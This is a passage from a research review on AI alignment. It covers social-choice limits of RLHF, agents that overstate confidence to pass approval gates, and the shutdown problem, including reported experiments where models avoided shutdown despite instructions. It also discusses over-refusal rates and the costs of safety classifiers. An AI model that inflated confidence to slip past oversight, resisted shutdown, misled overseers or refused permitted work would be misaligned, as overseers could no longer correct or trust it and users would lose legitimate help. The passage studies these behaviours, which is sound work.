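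Arrow's theorem applies to methods that produce a single ranking, but a language model doesn't need one, because it already picks its answers partly at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called a maximal lottery, which chooses the probabilities so that no other answer, or mix of answers, would beat it by majority on average. For Mishra's raters, the lottery gives answer 1 with 50% probability, answer 2 with 40% and answer 3 with 10%. A system can also give different answers to different users.

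Mishra's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", rests on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people control over a private matter each. In his example, a prude and his neighbour have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book, even though both would prefer that the prude read it.

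Mishra infers that RLHF can protect the private preferences of at most one person. That follows only if the system must always respect unanimous preferences. A chatbot with personal settings can protect everyone's private choices, and these choices conflict with unanimous preferences only when users also care about what other people's chatbots tell them. Mishra's example, about two raters and three statements on a political party, doesn't contain this conflict, because granting both raters their protected choices produces a ranking that respects the only preference they share.

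### A conflict inside one person's values

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepted that Arrow's conditions may not apply to AI and turned to population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems in this field. One of them starts from a million people with excellent lives, say at a welfare level of 100, and takes four steps:

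1. Raise their welfare to 101 and add a much larger number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make the outcome worse.
2. If there are enough added people, an equal population of the same size, with everyone at level 2, is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is an improvement, so the result is better than the original million.
4. But a population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so the result can't be better than the original million.

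Each step seems reasonable, yet no consistent ranking of outcomes allows all four. Ratings and personal settings don't help, because a single person can hold all four beliefs. Eckersley therefore recommends that AI systems in high-stakes settings be uncertain about their goals. Any definite ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one is 25% or more. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n steps, at least one of these probabilities is 1/n or more.

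The theorem matters for decisions that affect who will exist, which Eckersley argues include some decisions about medical resources. It doesn't apply to most of what a chatbot does. An uncertain system still has to act, and Eckersley concedes that none of its options, such as asking a human or doing nothing, is ideal.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

RLHF already combines people's preferences. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model with unlimited data and the ability to give any answer any score would rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, so the theorem does not rule out standard reward learning.

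When answers are scored by rank, adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, and the developer adds Y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y. The majority now ranks them X, Y, Y′ and the minority ranks them Y, Y′, X. If an answer gets one point for each answer ranked below it, then for every 100 raters X gets 120 points and Y gets 140, so Y wins. Language models produce many near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues fixed the problem by giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, though a designer must still decide what counts as close.

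Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they have to generalise to new answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They proved that standard reward learning with these models can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

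Their construction works with a 60/40 split. Suppose answers vary in detail and warmth. The majority likes both but cares four times as much about warmth, while the minority cares only about having less detail. The raters compare six answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the model has to fit all the comparisons with one pair of weights, and the best fit is about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for warmth. With these weights, the lost detail lowers c′'s score more than the added warmth raises it, so c′ scores below c.

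Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids this failure. It scores each answer by how many other answers it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can put there without overriding a unanimous preference. The rule reproduces the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a linear reward can express it. They stress that their results are theoretical, and they didn't test the rule on a language model.

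Later work has made the problem look more manageable. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than the standard linear model, on both synthetic and real preference data. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF does follow consistent majorities if only one person judges each pair. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximising people's total welfare under linear rewards is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can usually solve quickly.

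*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares linear preferences to restrictions on which rankings people can have, such as single-peakedness. Linear preferences are a weak safeguard against cycles, though, because a cycle can form among just three answers that differ in two features.

### One reward for a divided population

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proved what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer Y just as often. In the pooled data, X wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this data would score X above Y by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.3. The majority's data alone would give a difference of 2.2 and the minority's −2.2, so the pooled reward matches neither group's preferences.

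The last stage of training then magnifies the small difference, multiplying the odds of X by exp(0.32/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model starts with even odds and β is 0.1, it ends up answering X 96% of the time.

Under the theorem, the trained system falls short of what would be best for a group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so ε(1 − η) for the minority is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear reward and one group that stands apart from the rest. Its last step should square ε(1 − η), which gives 0.23 here, so the published minimum is too high, but the corrected one is still above zero.

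Despite its name, the result applies to more than single rewards. No mix of X and Y is best for both groups, so any system that treats all users alike must be less than optimal for at least one group, however many reward models it uses.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, which makes a different compromise. It sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. Training then improves the system for whichever group is worst off. If answer X is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and answer Y is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority, the system should give each answer half of the time. Each group then gets 0.5, instead of 0.96 for the majority and 0.04 for the minority, but the average over all people falls from 0.59 to 0.50.

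A third answer may be better than any mix. Suppose Z is worth 0.8 to both groups. MaxMin and a rule that maximises the average both choose Z. A Borda count of the rankings still chooses X, with 120 points to Z's 100, because rankings don't show how much the minority dislikes X.

Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment also had a good compromise available. In their simulated data, 80% of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. The single-reward system's reviews could therefore have been shorter without being less positive.

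The second experiment used wishes that really conflict. GPT-4 played two groups of users, one that wanted answers a young pupil could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. As the ratio of the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% to 42%. Against the original model, MaxMin's answers won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. With a single reward trained on equal groups, the answers won 56% and 52%. There were only 50 test prompts, so these differences are suggestive at best.

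MaxMin doesn't specify who counts as a group. A designer must set the number of groups in advance, and a group with 1% of users counts as much as one with 40% when the method picks the worst off. The method also has to compare welfare between groups, but comparisons made within each group don't show how welfare differs between them. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group looks worst off.

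Asking each person for more comparisons can supply some of the missing information. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may be nearly indifferent or bitterly divided, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under fairly mild conditions. They also describe a result by Gölz and colleagues on how much welfare can be lost when this information is missing. With one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case loss that grows with how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. Maximal lotteries have the smallest possible worst-case loss, while standard reward learning can lose at least twice as much.

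### Decisions that everyone has to share

Conitzer and colleagues compare choosing between one AI system and several to choosing a restaurant as a group. If tastes differ strongly, the group can split up. But splitting divides people unnecessarily, and separate systems with different goals could conflict. A national government may also need one system for all its citizens. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can reinforce what users already believe.

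Other decisions affect people who aren't using the system. Whether a chatbot should help someone make a weapon can't depend on that user's settings. Arrow's theorem fits these decisions better, because everyone is subject to the same policy. Developers can still ask how strongly people feel, and preferences about how strict a policy should be may well be close to single-peaked.

Conitzer and colleagues look to social choice theory for methods to handle these cases. For example, a jury could rank the possible answers, and the developer could combine the rankings using an openly chosen rule before training the reward model. Mishra also wants developers to disclose their voting rules, which makes sense since three reasonable rules picked three different winners for the same 23 people.

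People may also disagree about the rule. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process rather than one fixed set of values. Großmann replies that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but people who disagree about an outcome can often accept the same procedure for settling it, as the losing side does in most elections.

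## Do incentives rule out a useful agent that defers to people?

People can supervise an AI agent only if it honestly reports how likely it is to fail and lets them stop it. Several theorems suggest that an agent rewarded for useful work will often gain by doing neither.

### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a program and reports how confident it is that the change will work. If it reports at least 80%, it may go ahead. Otherwise a person reviews the change. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a gate can't have all three of these properties:

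- Helpfulness means that it always picks the action with the highest task reward.
- Calibration means that it reports its true chance of success on every task.
- Autonomy means that the gate approves everything it does.

The proof is short. It assumes that on some tasks the most useful action has less than an 80% chance of success. An agent that is both helpful and calibrated picks that action and reports its true chance of success, so the gate rejects it. The argument doesn't depend on incentives, and its conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, because an overseer who sets a threshold wants the gate to reject some actions.

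An agent can have any two of helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. It can be helpful and calibrated if it asks permission when unsure, and helpful and autonomous if it overstates its confidence. It can be calibrated and autonomous if it chooses safer but less useful actions, provided every task has such an action that passes the gate. Lovén and colleagues call their result "a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure".

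### Why an agent would overstate its confidence

The result about incentives is more informative. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a reported probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. An agent with a 70% chance of success that reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 0.8, its expected score is 0.22. In general, reporting r when the true chance is p adds (r − p)² to the expected score, so the true probability is the only best report. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property strictly proper.

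Now suppose developers also reward the agent for actions that the gate approves. Leaving out a term that the report can't change, its payoff is

autonomy weight × chance of approval × task reward − calibration weight × (r − p)²

Suppose the task reward is 1 and a gate approves only reports of 0.8 or more. An agent with a true confidence of 0.7 loses 0.01 times the calibration weight by reporting 0.8, but gains the whole autonomy weight. It therefore does better by overstating whenever the autonomy weight is more than 1% of the calibration weight. With a true confidence of 0.6, the threshold is 4%.

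A linear gate approves a report of r with probability r. With an autonomy weight of 0.1 and a calibration weight of 1, the agent maximises 0.1r − (r − p)², where p is the truthful report. Its best report is always p + 0.05, so an overseer who knows this can subtract 0.05 to recover p. Building the subtraction into the gate doesn't change the agent's best report, because the gate's slope stays the same.

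The correction works only if the overseer knows the weights and the task reward, because the shift depends on both. For example, if the reward is 0.5, the shift is 0.025. The correction also fails near the top of the scale, since every agent with a true confidence above 0.95 reports 1. A linear gate is also a poor filter, because it would approve an action with a 30% chance of success about 35% of the time.

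An overseer with a step gate can raise the threshold instead. If the autonomy weight is 1% of the calibration weight and the overseer wants to approve actions with at least an 80% chance of success, the threshold should be 0.9. Agents with a true confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 will report exactly 0.9, while those below 0.8 would lose more in calibration than they would gain in autonomy by exaggerating that far. The gate then makes every decision correctly, even though many reports are false. This stops working once the autonomy weight exceeds 4% of the calibration weight, because even a threshold of 1.0 will then let through some agents below 0.8. It can also fail if task rewards vary, since agents with more to gain exaggerate more.

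When reports bunch at the threshold, they lose information that subtraction can't restore. An overseer who sees 0.9 can't tell whether the true chance is 0.8 or 0.89, which matters to anyone who later wants to review the riskiest approvals. An agent can even bunch its reports and still be well calibrated by the usual test. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and 70% on the other half, and always reports 0.825. It succeeds on 82.5% of its tasks, so it passes the test, and a gate at 0.8 approves everything. By that weaker definition it has all three properties. But its reports don't help anyone find the risky tasks, which is why Lovén and colleagues require the agent to report the true chance on each task.

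### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task, and a program chose the one with the highest payoff. The researchers tested 540 configurations, combining six answer counts, six autonomy weights, three thresholds and five random seeds. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to each piece of its answer. In an earlier run, they had asked the model to state its confidence, and it gave 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers.

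With 32 answers to choose from, an autonomy weight four times the calibration weight made the average Brier score 41% worse than it was with no autonomy reward (d = 1.10, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Without an autonomy reward, choosing among 32 answers instead of taking the first one improved the score by 50% (d = 1.31), so selection by itself did not cause the overconfidence. Confidence reports also bunched just above the threshold of 0.7, as predicted. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below that threshold, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection.

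The largest effect (d = 5.35) is the least informative. Confidence exceeded accuracy by much more on tasks below the threshold than on the others, but this difference was even larger (d = 6.47) when the program chose answers at random, so it seems to come mostly from the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks. Lovén and colleagues also warn that counting each answer separately inflated the effect.

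All five of their predictions held up on two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, although the researchers had revised two of the five tests after first setting them. A bigger limitation is that their program maximised the payoff directly, with access to the correct answers. This confirms that the payoff favours overconfident answers, which the algebra already implies, but it doesn't show that training on the payoff would teach a model to exaggerate. With a step gate, an agent whose confidence is 0.7 gains nothing by reporting 0.75, so training that changes reports in small steps may never reach the reward at 0.8.

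### Delegates and critics

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. One is commitment, in which the agent hands over every task where its honest confidence is too low to a trusted person or a stronger system. The work still gets done if the delegate is competent and something forces the agent to report honestly. The researchers assume this enforcement exists, and checking reports afterwards is slow. By their formula, it takes about 2,400 comparable tasks to detect an exaggeration of 0.05 with a 5% risk of error in either direction. Commitment therefore leaves the agent's incentive to exaggerate in place and shifts the burden to reviewers and enforcers.

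The other is role separation. A second model, the critic, reports the confidence, and developers reward it only for calibration. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic has to estimate the chance of success as well as the agent can. If its estimates are slightly off, the gate lets through a share of risky actions roughly proportional to the error. Tasks the critic blocks also go undone unless someone else does them.

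### The shutdown problem

An agent is corrigible if it accepts, and preferably helps with, people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, never to prevent or cause the press, to build only systems that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

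Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected value is 7. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, it gets 9, so it has an incentive to do so. If it values shutting down at 15 instead, it does better by pressing the button itself. To remove both incentives, the agent must value the two outcomes exactly equally, whatever happens to it later.

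Stuart Armstrong proposed balancing the agent's incentives with compensation. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives the utility it would have expected without the press. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with a version of this rule shuts down on command and won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But they found two ways their version fails.

One problem is that the agent won't accept any inconvenience to make other machines obey the button. If it writes software for a building site's heavy machinery, it will leave out the shutdown code whenever that saves a moment's work, because the compensation cancels any loss after a press. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

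The agent also gains by "managing the news". Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects to earn 5 by watching the toss. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected earnings without a press are then 10, so the agent earns 10 after heads and receives 10 in compensation after tails. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. If the compensation were what the agent would have earned from that same toss without a press, it would be zero after tails, and the agent would gain nothing by building the arm. They considered the problem with other machines harder to fix.

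These are failures of particular designs. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of the two goals would work, but they didn't prove it, and they described the problem as "wide-open".

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general results. The first of his three theorems concerns situations in which an agent can change the chance of a press at no cost. It has six premises about the agent:

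- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it likes equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
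- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Such an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers to keep running, and try to get them to press it if it prefers to shut down. It is safe only if it has no preference between the two.

Thornley's next theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. An agent that prefers to discover more facts might find between 0 and 5 in a short run or in a long run, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. If 3 facts in a short run are exactly as good as 2 in a long run, then 3 in a long run must be better than 3 in a short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

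The last theorem shows that a patient agent will even give something up to influence the button. Suppose the agent would rather find 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 6 on each day. If it likes 6 on each day at least as much as 6 today followed by a shutdown, it must also prefer 5 today and 8 tomorrow to that shutdown option. It will then give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. If it prefers the shutdown, a similar argument shows that it will give something up to cause it.

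The theorems prove that any useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their premises, not that such an agent is impossible. Thornley uses them as a list of premises to vary, much as Dardashti recommends for physics.

### Would the agent listen to a request?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's theorem about free tampering leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome may prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes also won't see obeying and defying them as equally good, so the theorem's premise about tampering does not hold.

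Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that developers could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything we want without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. They disagree about what training produces, which the theorems can't settle.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply ended the resistance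 in the three models they tested. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour, though nothing important was at stake in these tasks.

### Dropping complete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. Someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. Similarly, an agent could prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one. In practice, it chooses at random between runs of different lengths.

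Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how its actions change the chances of different run lengths. Suppose an agent earns 10 coins in a short run and 70 in a long one, each equally likely. Blocking the button would make the long run 90% likely but cost 1 coin. An ordinary agent would block it, because that raises its expected earnings from 40 to 63. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking leaves it with 9 coins instead of 10 in a short run and 69 instead of 70 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. This holds even if the agent's other goals are bad.

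To train such an agent, developers lower its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and keep it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent can then do well only by choosing the length at random. Thornley and his co-authors report that this works for simple agents. Thorstad writes that Carissa Cullen and colleagues achieved nearly optimal results with deep reinforcement learning on small grids.

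One objection is that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. The ice cream eater could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but a designer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

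A reader of Thornley's earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, raised a more practical problem. Deceiving people may help an agent earn more in a run of any given length, and avoiding shutdown can be a side effect of the deception. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent, because it also has to plan for situations in which people let it keep running despite terrible behaviour. Thornley's proposal removes one motive for resisting shutdown, but the agent can still have other reasons to mislead the people who decide whether to shut it down.

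Thorstad objects to how much Thornley's agent gives up. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 101 by first extending the run, an ordinary agent always extends it, while Thornley's agent chooses at random and averages 51. The loss can be arbitrarily large, and Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture it because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The loss is small if people can extend a run themselves whenever they want more work done, but large if only the agent can tell that more time would be worthwhile.

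### Putting safety strictly first

An agent that shares people's goals won't necessarily defer to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI assistant that can act or wait for a person who may switch it off. Each knows things the other doesn't. If the assistant knows that a program is safe and the person can't see this, waiting may lead to a pointless shutdown. Giving either side more information can make the assistant wait more often or less often, so designers may have to choose between deference and results.

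Aran Nayebi, who also proved the lower bounds on communication, gives his agent five separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. An earlier score always takes priority over a later one, so no amount of task reward can justify disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for utilities of this kind, in which some goals outweigh any amount of others.

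Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game, over one step or many, even if the person is not fully rational. The guarantee also covers new agents that the agent creates, which the compensation rule that Soares and colleagues analysed did not cover. But the guarantee assumes the agent has learned the five scores correctly and plans well. When learning or planning is imperfect, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors. Nayebi also proves that no method can verify corrigibility in every case for an agent that someone may have hacked.

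Strict priorities can also paralyse an agent. If every action carries some tiny risk to the off-switch, an agent that always prioritises the switch will spend all its effort reducing that risk and never get to the task. Nayebi addresses this by having the safety scores test only the current step. The agent can always satisfy the first score by waiting, and once a person approves an action, the agent carries it out. Deference is then compatible with useful work, but the work depends on how quickly and how well people can review the agent's proposals.

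## Have the measured costs of safety fallen?

The alignment tax is the loss of usefulness or ability that comes with making a system safer. For example, an agent that asks a person to approve every step gets less done. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 63% to 56% has an alignment tax of 7 percentage points.

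*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is the assumption *EvalSafetyGap* warns against. A developer can reduce the tax by accepting a less safe model, which only moves along the frontier, or by finding an equally safe method that loses less performance. A better method improves the known frontier, meaning the best combinations of safety and performance anyone has achieved, but doesn't change what is possible.

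### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

In early 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained chatbots with RLHF on human judgements of which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The two kinds of judgement conflicted because raters often found an evasive answer the least harmful, so models trained heavily on harmlessness became evasive. Small models also did worse on standard tests after this training, but the largest ones did about as well as before or better.

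Later that year the same group introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model also judges harm. Raters found the resulting chatbots less harmful than similarly helpful ones trained with ordinary RLHF. Part of the gain came from defining the goal better. The new models explained their objections to harmful requests, and the researchers now told raters to prefer such explanations to evasive answers.

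By 2026 both kinds of error were rare in Anthropic's tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 compares several models in seven languages, on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Anthropic tested each model on its own and then in its chat app, which adds written safety instructions.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: alone / in the app | Refusals of harmless requests: alone / in the app |
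|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |

The app's instructions make every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, so they move each model along a tradeoff. The differences between models in the app look more like real progress. There, Fable 5.1 does better than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on both measures, and it matches Fable 5 on harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. Without the instructions, however, it gives more unsafe responses than Fable 5 and refuses almost as many harmless requests.

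These small percentages can still add up to many refusals. For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevent about 49 unsafe responses per 1,000 harmful requests and cause about 3.4 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If people send 1,000 such harmless requests for every harmful one, the instructions cause about 70 refusals of harmless requests for each unsafe response they prevent. Anthropic's grading is also deliberately strict. It counts as unsafe many responses that discourage drug use but include details meant to make it less dangerous, and some people would call those responses helpful.

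Progress isn't uniform either. Anthropic reports that, in tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

### The cost of a filter

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that it uses in production. A classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such programs on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, a system with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, whereas an earlier prototype had refused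 far more.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the earlier design with three newer ones:

| Design | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
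| A cheaper classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Most of the savings come from running the large classifier less often. In the third design, a classifier that uses a third as much compute screens all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to the large one. The total is 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The last design replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, which reduces the total by another factor of eight.

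Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add about 1% to computation and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Those two refusal rates come from different measurements. In the paper's table, which compares the designs directly, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the last step increased them.

The evidence for better protection is also weaker than it appears in the table. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and one in 198,000 attempts against the last design. If both were equally secure, a difference at least this favourable to the last design would occur about 15% of the time. But computing requirements fell by over 96% with no sign of weaker protection, so the best known tradeoff between protection and computation clearly improved.

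### Stronger models, wider filters

Anthropic used much broader filters when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough, because the model could help with real research. Its classifiers sent cybersecurity requests and most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

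Refusals were much more common for people working in those fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, counted refusals on about 35% of them. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% for the same model doesn't contradict these results, because it leaves out the classifiers. Refusals had largely moved from the model to the classifiers around it, and a test of the model alone can't detect those.

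Safety restrictions can make a model's answers worse without causing refusals, and a test that counts refusals would record those answers as help. Fortune (2026) reported that one set of restrictions in Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without users being told. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. The reduction could therefore come partly from separating dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately and partly from accepting more risk.

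Fable 5 still blocked questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research. A better classifier may not fix this. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request. A filter that uses only the text has to allow both or block both. Anthropic avoids this conflict by also checking who is asking and giving approved researchers wider access.

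### Safety training and reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They took three such models, all built from the same base model, and trained each on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave the same short thought before every refusal. The other, SafeChain, included long reasoning. This table shows each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, followed by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully:

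| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6%, 60.4% | 35.4%, 0.8% | 51.5%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.5%, 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.8%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer and much worse at reasoning. s1.1's average accuracy on three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the base model scored before it was trained to reason. This is probably because the safety data contained only short thoughts, which trained the model out of reasoning at length.

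Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results are more mixed. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer, so the method failed rather than trading accuracy for safety. DeepSeek lost about 1 point, or two of 198 questions, while its rate of harmful answers fell by almost 9 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain suited DeepSeek because a related DeepSeek model wrote the data. The SafeChain paper had also reported that the data improved reasoning on some tests.

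Later researchers have tried many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better tradeoff, so the length of the examples can't fully explain the damage from DirectRefusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for safe behaviour that a program can check.

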